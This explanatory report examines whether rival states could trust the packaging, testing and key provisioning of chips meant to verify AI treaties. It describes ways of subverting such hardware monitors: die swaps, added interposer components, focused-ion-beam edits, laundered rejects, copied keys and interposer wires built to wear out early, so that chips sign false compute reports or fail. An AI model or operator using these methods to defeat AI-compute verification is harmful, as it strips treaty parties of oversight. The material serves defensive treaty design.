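# Trust in the Packaging, Assembly and Testing of Chips that Verify AI Treaties

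## What happens to a chip between the wafer and the finished part?

A chip factory, or fab, makes wafers, which are thin discs of silicon that each carry hundreds or thousands of copies of one circuit. Other machines, usually in another building and often in another country, then cut each wafer into single pieces called dies, fix each die into a protective housing called a package, test it, and load it with settings and secret keys before it ships. The industry calls these later steps assembly and test. Two rival states that had signed a treaty on AI and needed a chip they both trusted would have to consider these steps, which most chip buyers never think about.

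### What the chip would do

Suppose two states agree to limit how they train large AI models. Each would want evidence of what the AI chips in the other's data centres are computing, and several groups of researchers have proposed getting that evidence from hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that can read the data going in and out. The processor would sign statements about the work, for instance that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact amount or the model. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would wipe the signing key. The firmware could also block work that breaks agreed rules, though the designers treat that as optional.

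Such a chip can also go in other places. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of checking. Three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies) and three on hardware: security features inside the AI chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors such as power meters whose readings go to physically secured chips for analysis. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements, four of which include checks built into the AI chips. In all these schemes, a verification chip is a security chip whose reports or signatures one treaty party relies on to judge whether another is complying.

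The host is the party whose data centre holds the chip, and the inspector is the party that reads the chip's reports. In a treaty between rivals, each side would be both, with opposite fears in the two roles.

The host's first worry is that a chip built by the inspector might copy out the host's most valuable models and data, which it sits beside. The second is that the chip might contain a hidden shut-off switch. Some proposals include a declared switch. Under the draft treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an Executive Council could disable chips remotely when it cannot verify compliance. One option in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is a system of operating licences through which each bloc could switch off much of the other's AI hardware. Designers can make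 a declared switch less threatening, for example by letting a licence from any one of several major states keep a chip running, but they cannot do this for a switch that nobody has declared. A host that had refused a declared switch would still wonder whether the chip contained a secret one.

The inspector fears forged reports. A chip built by the host could sign whatever the host liked. Even if the chip works correctly, anyone with a copy of its private key can sign false reports on an ordinary computer, and the signatures will check out. *ZTEE*, an essay on the supply chain of secure chips by the cryptocurrency research organisation Flashbots, treats this as one of the most obvious holes in chips already on sale. So neither side can build the chip alone and hand it over.

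### Where the talks stand

No treaty yet requires a verification chip. In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the two governments would open a dialogue by November. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that in the dialogue the two sides would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that AI systems make (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As Bessent described them, none of these steps would put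 one side's inspectors or hardware into the other's data centres.

Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

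Wider talks have not gone further. A United Nations conference on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November with an agreement to work on a possible accord until 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), but this is far from agreement on a device. The reason to study the device now is that engineers would need years of lead time. Baker and colleagues note that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies on their list.

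### A batch of 10,000 chips

Suppose a batch contains 10,000 verification chips. Each has a single die, and 64 fine metal wires connect that die to its package. Suppose too that the host and the inspector both accept that, when the wafers leave the fab, every die on them matches the agreed design and contains nothing else.

A fab is a good place to hide a hardware Trojan, which is a hidden malicious change to a chip or its package. A Trojan usually has a trigger, such as a rare input or a set number of operations, and a payload, which might leak a key, skip a check or stop the chip. The chip behaves normally until the trigger occurs, so it passes ordinary tests. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, writes that the designer of a circuit block may add a secret function, or the manufacturer may alter the design during fabrication. Flashbots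 also considers Trojans that only weaken the chip's defences, so that a later physical attack succeeds. For treaty hardware, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers ways to increase trust that nobody has put a backdoor into the design or manufacture of the guarantee processor.

Assuming the wafers can be trusted rules out problems from the design or the fab. Any problem with these 10,000 chips must then arise during assembly, testing or transit, so the remaining question is whether two rivals could trust those steps. The assumption does not cover the wires, glue and resin, which come from other suppliers, or the keys, which do not exist yet.

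### From wafer to reel

**Wafer probe.** The wafers reach the assembly plant in a closed carrier, each marked by the fab with an identification code. For dies a few millimetres across, a handful of wafers is enough for the whole batch. A machine lowers fine needles onto the metal pads of one die, leaving a small scratch on each pad, then powers up the die, runs a test program and moves to the next. Whoever controls the program has about the deepest access to the chip that anyone will ever have, because its test circuits are still open. They can read and set the chip's internal state and, on many designs, burn tiny fuses that fix a serial number. The tester also writes a wafer map, a file that lists every die by row and column with its result. If 5 per cent of the dies fail here, the plant must start with about 10,530 to end with 10,000, and somebody has to count and destroy the roughly 530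 rejects, which still carry the genuine design.

Before dicing, a grinder thins the wafer from the back, and a worker or a machine mounts it on sticky film. A diamond saw or a laser then cuts along the blank lanes between the dies. This turns a few numbered wafers into thousands of tiny dies that look alike, so a missing one is easy to overlook. Unless a die carries a serial number that a tester can read out, only its place on the film links it to its entry in the wafer map.

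In die attachment, a pick-and-place machine reads the wafer map, lifts each good die off the film with a vacuum tip and sets it on adhesive on a lead frame, the metal part that will form the package's pins. An oven then hardens the adhesive. The machine picks dies by position, so it would also place a die from another source if someone had put one on the film. Well-run plants log each die's wafer coordinate, which strip of lead frames it went to, and where on the strip. The plant keeps this log in its own database, so its value to an inspector depends on who can edit it.

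**Wire bonding or flip-chip mounting.** A bonding machine joins each of the 64 pads to its lead with gold or copper wire, commonly around 20 micrometres thick, and welds both ends with heat, pressure and ultrasound. The batch needs 640,000 wires and 1.28 million welds. The die lies face up and uncovered throughout, so an inspector with a microscope could compare its surface and every wire with a drawing, but a dishonest worker could also reach them easily. The plant keeps the bonding program, the machine's log of force and ultrasonic power, and the results of pull tests, in which technicians tear wires off a few sample parts to measure their strength.

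Flip-chip mounting uses solder joints instead of wires. Machines put solder bumps on the pads while the dies are still part of the wafer, then place each die face down on a small circuit board called a substrate and melt all the bumps at once. Resin then fills the gap. The records are similar, but the joints and the circuit side of the die face the substrate, where a microscope cannot view them. For a small chip with 64 connections, wires are cheap, adequate and easier to inspect.

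**Encapsulation.** A press forces hot epoxy around the die and wires, and the epoxy sets in a few minutes. After that, inspecting the die requires X-rays or a similar method, or destroying the package. A laser writes a part number and a date or lot code on the top, and a machine cuts the strip into separate parts. The plant keeps the epoxy batch numbers and press settings. The marking is weak evidence because any plant with a marking laser can write the same characters.

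In the final test, a handler presses each finished part into a socket, and a tester checks it again through the pins, often at high and low temperature. The test shows that the wires conduct and the chip responds correctly, but not what else may be under the epoxy. The contacts can leave faint marks on the pins. The tester also writes a log, which an inspector can match to the log from wafer probe only if each die holds a readable serial number. Even then, the match is less reliable if the number is easy to copy.

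**Provisioning.** The chip gets its identity, keys and settings at wafer probe, at final test or later. The common method is key injection, in which a machine outside the chip generates the private key and burns it in. Flashbots rules this out for chips that strangers must be able to trust, because whoever generated the key can keep a copy. A chip can instead make its own key, either from electrical noise or from a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose random manufacturing variation serves as a fingerprint. Bellemare prefers the PUF, since an attacker may be able to image the fuses that store a noise-based key. Flashbots would combine the two. It also points out that a noise-based key can be generated after the chip reaches its operator, when the people who handled it earlier are less of a threat.

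Someone reads the public half of each key out of the chip and enters it in a registry, and later signatures count as genuine if they match an entry. A false entry would therefore let an impostor chip pass as genuine. A copied private key is harder to discover than a false entry, because the copying may leave no trace on the chip. In the basic scheme of *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the device also receives during assembly the public keys of the states that must approve every change to its rules. Once provisioning is over, the plant should close the test circuits.

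**Shipping.** Workers load the parts into trays or onto reels of plastic tape, seal them in moisture-proof bags and label the bags with the quantity, lot and date. The whole batch fits in a box that one person can carry. Couriers, customs officers and warehouse staff handle the box before it reaches the factory that solders the chips onto boards. The evidence of the trip is the shipping papers, label scans and any seals the sender used. Flashbots estimates that as many as ten parties may gain access to a chip between fabrication and delivery, a period that includes packaging and testing.

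### Packages with several dies

The chip in the example has about the simplest package possible for a verification chip: one die, one lead frame, 64 wires, glue and epoxy. Large AI chips have much more complex packages. Their makers place several smaller dies, called chiplets, side by side on an interposer, a wiring layer that carries signals between them, and often add stacks of memory. Each die may have its own designer, fab and wafer probe. The package has thousands of connections, which are hidden from view. An active interposer also contains transistors, so it is another chip to check. According to *InterPUF* (2026), the move to outside foundries and chiplet suppliers has greatly increased the opportunities for attack, and an interposer that nobody can verify puts the whole package at risk.

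Some engineers propose using the same structure for security. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a trusted domestic fab makes an active interposer on an older production process, and untrusted chiplets can communicate only through it. According to the paper, this makes it impossible to spoof messages between chiplets, because the network interfaces sit in the trusted layer. Designers can also hide part of the wiring in the interposer, so that a chiplet's foundry never has the full circuit. Both ideas suit a single owner with its own fab. They work less well between rivals, because each side would suspect a fab that the other trusts, and hidden wiring makes a chip harder to inspect.

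Package complexity affects where a treaty should put its verification chip. Security features inside an AI chip share that chip's package, with all its dies and suppliers. Baker and colleagues note that designers could optimise a separate device for security and retrofit it to existing AI chips. Such a device can be as simple as one die and 64 wires, so inspectors have far less to examine.

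## What can be changed after the wafer leaves the fab?

Even if the host and the inspector both accept the wafers for the 10,000 verification chips, a dishonest person could still compromise the chips in five broad ways between the fab and the data centre. They could put a different die in the package, add a component next to the right die, edit the die itself, pass off rejected or surplus dies as good ones, or, if the package holds several dies, alter a chiplet or the interposer underneath. A dishonest host would want the chips to make false reports, while a dishonest inspector would want them to leak the host's data or contain a hidden off switch.

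Someone who puts an impostor die into the package before provisioning, when the public keys are entered in the registry, can get that die's own key registered. After that, a tamperer has to extract the private key that matches the registered one from the genuine die, or leave that die in place and work around it.

### A different die

The host could have a substitute die made that has its pads in the same places as the agreed one, passes the same electrical tests, and signs whatever the host wants. An inspector could substitute a die that sends accurate reports but also keeps a copy of the data it reads. The host would need a fab willing to make the die, and either someone at die attachment to put it in the package or someone who can exchange a finished reel for another. Designing the die is probably the most expensive part, but it would cost less if the verification chip's design were public,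 as it may well need to be so that both sides can check it.

A swap leaves evidence. For each impostor die, there is a leftover genuine one that somebody has to hide or destroy. Unless the host copied the agreed layout almost exactly, anyone who opens the package and compares the die with a reference picture will detect the swap. An X-ray of the closed package is much less useful because it can show the size of a die and the position of its wires, but not much of the transistor pattern (Huang, 2023, *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*).

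Counterfeiters already sell parts with the wrong die inside. A well-known example is the FT232RL, a chip from the Scottish company FTDI that connects electronics to a USB port. In 2014 Zeptobars, a site that publishes photographs of opened chips, compared a genuine part with a fake and found a different die in the fake, a general-purpose microcontroller programmed to imitate FTDI's chip. FTDI could detect many of the fakes because they responded differently to one kind of memory write, and later that year it released a driver that disabled them. But the fakes did the job buyers wanted, so they would have passed an ordinary functional test.

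Labels don't help either. Andrew Huang's *On MicroSD Problems* (bunnie studios, 2010) describes a lot of Kingston memory cards that began to cause failures in December 2009 on the production line in China for the chumby One, a small internet-connected device. The factory had about a thousand of these cards, which came from an authorised Kingston distributor. Huang, the engineer who later wrote the X-ray comparison, was overseeing production. He collected more cards from shops and wholesalers, read out their electronic identity data, and dissolved the packages of seven cards in nitric acid to see the dies.

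The normal Kingston cards contained a Toshiba memory chip and a Toshiba controller, the small processor that manages the memory. The irregular card had a memory chip from the same source, but its controller was the same type as the one in an outright fake that Huang had bought in a Shenzhen market. The irregular card was also the only one of the seven whose dies lay side by side instead of in a stack. One of the best-built cards in the group was a Samsung card with no printing on its face.

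Kingston told Huang that the irregular cards were authentic and exchanged them, but never explained their odd identity data, and Huang did not call them fakes. He writes in his 2023 paper that every card he opened had advertised the same brand and capacity. This is slightly overstated, since his original list includes a SanDisk card as well as the blank Samsung one. His conclusion that anyone who needs high trust must look past the markings does not depend on that claim. Documents would not have helped much either, because he watched vendors in the Shenzhen markets put loose cards into Kingston retail packaging and stick on a certificate with a hologram.

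Huang looked inside the cards only because they failed. A state that swapped dies would make sure its replacements worked well, so the inspector could not count on a failure to prompt a closer look.

### An extra component beside the right die

The host can also leave the genuine die where it is and put something next to it. The best-documented case comes from bank cards. In May 2011 the French banks' card organisation, GIE Cartes Bancaires, noticed that criminals in Belgium were using a dozen cards stolen in France a few months earlier. *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results* (Ferradi, Géraud and colleagues, 2015) describes the forensic investigation that a court then ordered. About 40 forged cards surfaced. In each, the forgers had wired a genuine chip, cut from a stolen card, to a programmable chip that sat between it and the shop's payment terminal. Both chips were inside the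 plastic body of another stolen card.

The terminal exchanged messages only with the second chip, which relayed most of them to the genuine one but answered the PIN check itself, so the thieves did not need the PIN. The idea came from a 2010 academic paper in which Murdoch and colleagues demonstrated the attack with a general-purpose circuit board and remarked that shrinking it was mostly a mechanical problem. The net loss was under €600,000 over 7,000 transactions with 40 cards, according to Ferradi's slides on the case.

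Once investigators had a card, they found many signs of tampering. Heat had deformed the plastic around the chip, glue had been left behind, and the card was 0.4 to 0.7 millimetres too thick. X-rays showed added wires and weld points. The account number read from the chip did not match the one embossed on the plastic, and power measurements showed that the second chip was relaying messages. Even so, the forensic work took three months full-time, and the forgers had locked the second chip so that nobody could read out its program. The first sign of the fraud had come from the banks' own records. Courts eventually convicted the fraudsters, according to Softpedia's *X-Ray scans were needed to detect the forged credit cards*. The researchers say that a new authentication mode and checks in the payment network have since stopped this attack.

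If someone added a component to a verification chip's package, the genuine die would still be there with its registered key, so the chip would pass an identity check. The added component could not forge a signature, but it could change the data on the way in, and the genuine die would then sign a statement based on false readings. The guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose has to read the data going into and out of an AI chip, so it would be exposed to this tampering unless something authenticated those data before they reached the package. An inspector who wanted to spy could use an added component to record the same data.

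The card forgers worked on finished products. A packaging plant would have an easier job because it handles the die before encapsulation and could avoid the heat damage and the glue. Extra wires would be harder to avoid. In a package with one die and 64 wires, adding a second die with its own connections is about the most visible change possible on an X-ray. Xi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Assurance for Heterogeneous Integration*, call malicious components of this kind package-level hardware Trojans, to distinguish them from Trojans made of transistors on the die.

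### An edited die

Engineers can still change a die after it leaves the fab. A focused ion beam can cut or join single wires, and chip companies use this to debug prototypes. In a verification chip, one altered wire might disable a tamper sensor or fix a bit that should be random, while the chip kept its real identity and nearly all its real behaviour. Someone with access to the chip's test circuits might also be able to change a setting permanently without touching the silicon, by burning the wrong fuse at wafer probe.

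The work requires a bare die, an expensive machine and detailed knowledge of the circuit, and it is slow. *Lurking in the Shadows* (2025), a conference paper on altered interposers, assumes that an attacker can make a few such edits per device and finish about one device an hour. If that pace also held for dies, one machine would need 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months without a break, to edit the whole batch. But if 100 chips will watch the one cluster a host wants to hide, and the host knows which chips they are, it could edit them in about four days. An inspector could therefore make edits much less attractive by not letting the host know until late which chip will go where.

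An edit leaves a mark on the die's surface that a microscope can find until the die is covered in epoxy. The die is also off the production line for about an hour, and the plant's log should show the gap unless someone has altered it. After encapsulation, finding the edit requires opening the package or using much stronger imaging than an ordinary X-ray. Researchers have described even subtler Trojans that change only the doping (the trace impurities that make a transistor work), and Huang writes that most forms of inspection would miss them. These Trojans are inserted during wafer fabrication, so the assumption that both sides accept the wafers excludes them here.

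### Rejects and surplus

For someone who can edit the wafer map, the easiest option is to record a reject as a good part, which takes hardly any skill. The plant has about 530 rejects from wafer probe and may also hold spare good dies.

A reject sold as good could have a tamper sensor or random-number circuit that never worked. It would respond normally in the data centre but be much easier to attack. Surplus dies would give attackers chips to practise on. Learning to extract a key from a security chip probably means destroying many of them first, and a laboratory can do that quietly only with chips that nobody will miss. If a surplus chip's key also gets into the registry, the host owns a chip that signs valid reports but isn't on the inspectors' list of installed devices.

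Huang's memory cards may be an example. The irregular card had a serial number of 2,400, where a normal one had a number above 2.6 billion. Its date field was empty, and all the irregular cards had the same lot code, while the normal cards' code changed with every tray of 96. Huang suspected, but could not prove, that they came from a "ghost shift", in which a worker runs the production line off the books at night, often with material that was due to be destroyed. Such parts can look entirely authentic because they come off the same line as the genuine ones.

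Counting is the main defence. Each wafer has a known number of dies, and every die must be packaged, kept in a sealed store, or destroyed in front of both sides, with a record kept. Retired chips must be accounted for too, since Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, note that discarded chips often end up in new hardware. Without counts, bad parts are hard to find. Xi and colleagues list seven types of counterfeit, including overproduced and defective parts, and write that no single feature reliably identifies a counterfeit.

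### Has any state done it?

Nobody has publicly shown that any state tampered with chips during packaging. The best-known similar allegation is disputed and concerns circuit boards, on which chips are mounted after packaging. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported, in *The Big Hack*, that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on server boards made for the American company Super Micro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Super Micro all denied it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Department of Homeland Security said they had no reason to doubt the companies' statements, and in December 2018 Super Micro announced that an outside firm had tested its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting, but nobody has publicly produced one of the implants.

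Two technical papers refer to the story without adding any evidence for it. Xi and colleagues use "Big hack" as a name for what an untrusted packaging plant could do, and Rekhi and colleagues cite a news account of the story when they describe how an adversary might get sensitive information out of a chip.

States have tampered with other equipment on its way to a buyer. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe the US National Security Agency intercepting shipments of network equipment, installing implants and sending the boxes on. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and rigged its products for decades. In 2024 Israel hid explosives in pagers that Hezbollah bought. So two rivals would have good reason to worry about a packaging plant even without a known case there. The lack of known cases is probably partly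 because planting software is usually easier than changing a chip. It is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because hardly any buyers open the chips they receive.

### Chiplets and interposers

AI chips themselves come in packages with several dies, so a treaty that puts its verification functions inside the AI chip faces some further problems. The evidence for these problems comes almost entirely from research. *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* (2024) lists swapped chiplet dies among the risks and describes security as an afterthought in chiplet development, but reports few concrete examples of real-world attacks.

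A firm that buys a finished chiplet gets very little information about it. Shayan, Basu and Karri (2020) point out in *Security Assessment of Interposer-based Chiplet Integration* that ready-made chiplets hide the design stages at which engineers normally install defences against Trojans. They suggest using functionally diverse chiplets to detect and thwart Trojans, and work out the cost for a small processor and two other circuits. Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues (2022) add in *ToSHI* that the buyer has neither the chiplet's layout nor its test patterns, so only the chiplet's design house could check it. They found no independent body that does such checks and no universal standard for them.

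*A malicious chiplet.* *Hardware Trojan Threats to Cache Coherence in Modern 2.5D Chiplet Systems* (Chacon, Williams and colleagues, 2022) examines what one malicious chiplet could do to its neighbours. Processor cores keep local copies of the data they are using, and a set of rules called a coherence protocol keeps those copies consistent. Before a core writes to a piece of memory, it sends a request to a central directory, which makes the other cores discard their copies and records the requesting core as the owner. In the attack, a Trojan in one chiplet sends the same kind of request for data it should not have access to. The directory grants the request because it follows the protocol, which does not check which programs are allowed to use which memory. The Trojan can then write back any value.

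This attack worked in a simulated computer with 64 cores on eight chiplets. A victim program filled a list with ones and zeros, then read it back to add them up. With the Trojan active, the first entry came back as 5 instead of 1, and no software on the machine had any sign that something was wrong. Earlier attacks of this type needed the Trojan to sit on the path between the victim and its memory, but this one did not.

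The experiment was a simulation with one protocol, and the researchers gave the Trojan its target address in advance, though they argue that a real one could find a target by watching the traffic. They did not build the Trojan or test how easily someone could detect it. The attack also depends on chiplets sharing memory in this way, which a designer can choose to avoid. Still, the experiment suggests that it would be risky for a treaty to rely on a verification chiplet that keeps its records in memory shared with the chiplets it checks, because those records could be false even though their signatures were valid.

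On a circuit board, the wires between chips run outside the packages, where an engineer can probe them. An interposer puts those wires inside one package, under the dies. Almost everything one die sends to another crosses the interposer, so whoever makes it can reroute or tap the messages without touching any die. Any single die attached to it may also be able to listen in or inject false messages. Because the dies share power lines and sit close together, a die can pick up changes in voltage or temperature when its neighbour works hard, which may be enough to learn something about a secret key.

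Halder and Ray, of the University of Florida, analyze these threats in *Securing the Interconnect in Heterogeneous 3DICs* (2025), which reports no experiments. They name three possible attackers. A chiplet vendor could hide a Trojan that monitors the shared links while other dies exchange encryption keys. An interposer supplier could add circuits or covertly reroute signals, and an assembly house could change the connections when it joins the parts. They also describe a Trojan triggered by a condition found only in the finished stack, such as a particular pattern of temperatures. Each chiplet would pass its own tests, and the problem would start after assembly, when the layers on top make inspection hardest.

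*Wires that wear out early.* The threat analysis leaves open whether a change to the wiring would escape notice. *Lurking in the Shadows* tested one such change in simulations of a commercial type of interposer package. The change relies on electromigration, the slow movement of metal atoms that electric current causes in a wire. Eventually a gap opens and the wire breaks. In a narrower stretch of wire the current is denser and the metal gets hotter, so the gap opens sooner. A power wire that somebody has thinned in one spot will therefore work normally at first and fail later, without any extra circuit or trigger.

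The researchers modelled how long such wires last, aiming for failure within about a day of use after inspection. In one example, the change raised the resistance of a short piece of the power wiring by 10 per cent. But the power network is a mesh with many parallel paths, so the voltage loss across it grew by only 0.10 per cent on average and 1.02 per cent at worst, which would be hard to detect with an electrical test. After the wire broke, the loss was 2.15 per cent higher on average and 19.03 per cent higher at worst. With two altered wires, the worst-case increase after failure was about 37 per cent, which the researchers think may be enough to cause faults or stop the system.

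They then simulated an X-ray inspection that was easier than a real one, leaving out the large solder bumps that block X-rays, reducing the dies to plain silicon and keeping only one layer of wiring. Even then, they judged that the X-ray shadow of the tiny solder joints very reliably hides changes beneath them, and that inspecting the finished package cannot rule such changes out. Their main remedy is to X-ray the interposer by itself before any die is attached, which requires someone trusted to assemble the package afterwards.

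These results come from simulations at one typical temperature with simplified electrical models, and the attacker needs detailed knowledge of the design. If the attack works in practice, it would resemble the undeclared shut-off switch that a host would fear, except that nobody could choose exactly when it took effect. A host could also use it against its own monitoring equipment and claim the failures were accidental. The simple one-die package has no interposer to alter, but it is still vulnerable to this general type of sabotage. Xi and colleagues note that changing the recipe of the packaging materials can make a chip unreliable, and that this takes little advanced knowledge. A treaty would need a rule for what happens when unusually many verification chips fail.

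### Which firms would have to cooperate

Most of the tampering above is easier if more than one firm takes part. In a June 2025 paper that the US standards agency NIST published with University of Maryland researchers, Rekhi and colleagues propose a way to rank such combinations. They give a score of 10 to the worst case, in which everyone who could contribute to an attack cooperates. Then they remove one party at a time and see how far the score drops.

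The hardware Trojan scores cover three possible attackers: the designer, the integrator (the firm that combines circuit blocks into one design, not the one that assembles dies) and the manufacturer. The score falls to 8 if the manufacturer is not part of the attack and to 6 if the designer is not. The designer matters most because it knows the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that almost never occurs, while a manufacturer has to add hardware to a finished layout, where it is easier to find. A designer working with an integrator is a worse threat than a designer working with a manufacturer. The scores only rank the threats, so they don't measure how much worse an 8 is than a 6.

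This ranking fits the early stages of a chip's life better than the later ones. NIST's scheme groups packaging with fabrication as manufacturing, so it has no score for an honest fab and a dishonest packaging plant. The paper also claims that Trojans can enter only before packaging. That is mostly right for circuits on the die, but the bank card forgers added a whole chip to finished cards, and both Xi and colleagues and Halder and Ray treat the assembly plant as a place where Trojans can be inserted. The disagreement is largely about what counts as a Trojan, and a treaty inspector has to care about the wider definition.

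Other parts of the NIST paper apply well to treaty chips. The paper calls testing a security-critical stage because a dishonest tester can let bad chips through. Its second case study, on the theft of a chip's design, reaches the same judgement about provisioning, where the keys are. That study also finds the threat more severe when a manufacturer, with its broad knowledge of chips, cooperates with a user who has a working chip. Under a treaty, the host is such a user because it has the chips in its own building for years. Any plant that secretly works for the host would therefore create this more severe threat.

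After the wafers are accepted, the remaining parties in the example are the assembler, the tester (who often does the provisioning too) and anyone who could make other dies. The table lists what each could do to the 10,000 chips.

| Who is dishonest | What they could get into the batch | What could still expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Assembler only | An added component or an edited die; an impostor die, if it can pass the final test | Honest tests, an X-ray, leftover genuine dies |
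| Tester only | Rejects passed as good, copied private keys, false registry entries | Counts of dies and registry entries; a copied key may leave no trace |
| Assembler and a second fab | An impostor die that imitates the real one closely | Identity checks against records from wafer probe, opened samples |
| Assembler and tester | An impostor die with a valid registered key and matching records | Opened samples, and counts made by someone else |

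Cooperation between assembler and tester is the worst of these for an inspector, because those who made the change also write the records that should reveal it. It also requires the least conspiracy, because many chip companies give both jobs to a single outsourced assembly and test firm (OSAT), so one dishonest company, or one government with power over it, is enough. Splitting the jobs between firms that answer to different governments would force cheaters to cooperate across a border, but it would add a shipment during which someone could swap the parts.

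## Where are chips packaged and tested, and who controls the plants?

Splitting assembly and test between firms that answer to different governments works only if each side can tell which government has authority over each plant. This can be hard to determine because a plant may be in one country, belong to a company from another, and use technology from a third. The industry's market figures measure different things and give very different impressions of how concentrated the business is.

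### Head offices, firms and buildings

Firms headquartered in Taiwan and China together hold over 70 per cent of the OSAT market, according to Zeng (2026), in *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion*, a forecast from the market research firm IDC. The 24 OSAT firms listed in Taiwan took in about $24.1 billion from January to August 2026, up 27 per cent on a year earlier, according to Chen (2026), in *Charts*. The market's concentration in these two places is awkward for a treaty between the United States and China, because Chinese firms answer to one of the parties and Beijing would be unlikely to treat Taiwanese firms with many American customers as neutral.

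Chinese companies hold a larger share of the places in the global top ten for outsourced chip packaging and testing than of the revenue. Five of the ten were Chinese in 2025, according to Li, in *China claims five places in 2025 global OSAT top 10*, but the firms differ greatly in size. TrendForce's *Top 10 OSAT Companies of 2024 Revealed* (2025) puts the top ten's combined revenue in 2024 at $41.56 billion, of which Taiwan's ASE had $18.54 billion, or nearly 45 per cent. In the same ranking, America's Amkor had $6.32 billion and China's JCET and Tongfu Microelectronics had $5 billion and $3.32 billion, according to SemiMedia's *Top 10 OSAT vendors post modest growth in 2024*.

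ASE's lead is smaller than the ranking suggests, because the ranking uses the revenue of the whole group, which also builds electronic products for other companies. ASE Technology Holding (2026) reported that assembly, testing and materials brought in $10.2 billion in 2024 and $12.5 billion in 2025, when the whole group's revenue was $20.8 billion. Using the 2024 figure, and leaving the other nine firms' revenue unchanged, ASE's share of the top ten's combined revenue falls to about 31 per cent.

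The third measure is the number of plants in each place. SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, counts more than 820 assembly and test plants worldwide, up from 750 a year earlier, though some of the increase may come from better coverage. Unlike the OSAT figures, this total includes plants that chipmakers run for their own products. The table shows the regional figures from SEMI's *Worldwide Assembly & Test Facility Database* (2026). A dash means the database's summary gives no figure.

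| Region | OSAT plants | Chipmakers' own plants |
|---|---|---|
| China | more than 150 | about 45 |
| Taiwan | more than 130 | – |
| Southeast Asia | more than 60 | more than 50 |
| Americas | – | nearly 20 |

China and Taiwan have about 40 per cent of the plants, well below their share of the OSAT market. Counting plants gives a small test house the same weight as a factory with thousands of workers.

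Southeast Asia matters more by plant location than in rankings of outsourced assembly and test (OSAT) companies, partly because many of its plants belong to foreign companies. JCET, for example, bought Singapore's STATS ChipPAC in 2015. Amkor has its head office in Arizona, but its large plants are in Asia and Portugal. Z2Data's *Which Countries Does the World Rely On for Chip Assembly & Packaging?* places Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines among the top five countries for packaging analog and mixed-signal chips. Many of those chips use small, simple packages, so this list is a better clue to who could package a verification chip than the OSAT rankings are. The evidence is still limited, because Z2Data counts part numbers, which measure the variety of products rather than the volume.

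### Which kind of packaging a verification chip needs

AI accelerators, with their chiplets, interposers and stacked memory, need advanced packaging. The best-known process is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. TSMC has raised its target for this process to 125,000 wafers a month and still cannot meet demand, according to Zeng, so ASE now does some of the wafer probing and the final mounting on the substrate. UDN's *台積領軍 晶圓代工2.0大躍進 日月光、矽品等封測廠接單同步看旺* (2026), which reports an analysis by Counterpoint Research, adds Amkor and ASE's subsidiary SPIL to the firms that take TSMC's overflow. According to Counterpoint, advanced packaging capacity may grow by about 80 per cent in 2026.

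More than 170 of the plants in SEMI's database list AI and high-performance computing among their markets, but that doesn't mean they can package an accelerator. A plant that packages power chips for AI servers could presumably list the same market. If a treaty put its verification functions inside the AI chip, it would depend on TSMC and a few partners. One accelerator might also pass through two companies before it is finished, which would give inspectors a second set of staff and records to check.

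A separate verification chip with one die and 64 wires needs only ordinary packaging with a lead frame and wires, which plants in all four regions in the table can handle. Capacity is no obstacle either. Tongfu Microelectronics made about 45.9 billion parts in 2025, according to its annual report, *2025 年年度报告* (2026). That is 10,000 parts roughly every seven seconds.

Because the order is small, a commercial plant has little reason to clear a line and admit foreign inspectors for it. The treaty parties would probably have to pay far more than the packaging is worth. They would also have fewer plants to choose from if they wanted one with experience of security work. Makers of bank-card and passport chips often have independent laboratories audit the sites that handle their dies, under a certification scheme called Common Criteria, but most ordinary packaging plants have no reason to undergo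 these audits.

### Tongfu and AMD

Tongfu has its head office in Nantong, near Shanghai. In 2016 it bought 85 per cent of two packaging plants from the American chip designer AMD, which kept the other 15 per cent. One plant is in Suzhou, in eastern China, and the other is in Penang, Malaysia. The price was about $371 million, and China's state chip fund supplied roughly three quarters of it, according to Wilcox (2026), in *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*, an article from the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank.

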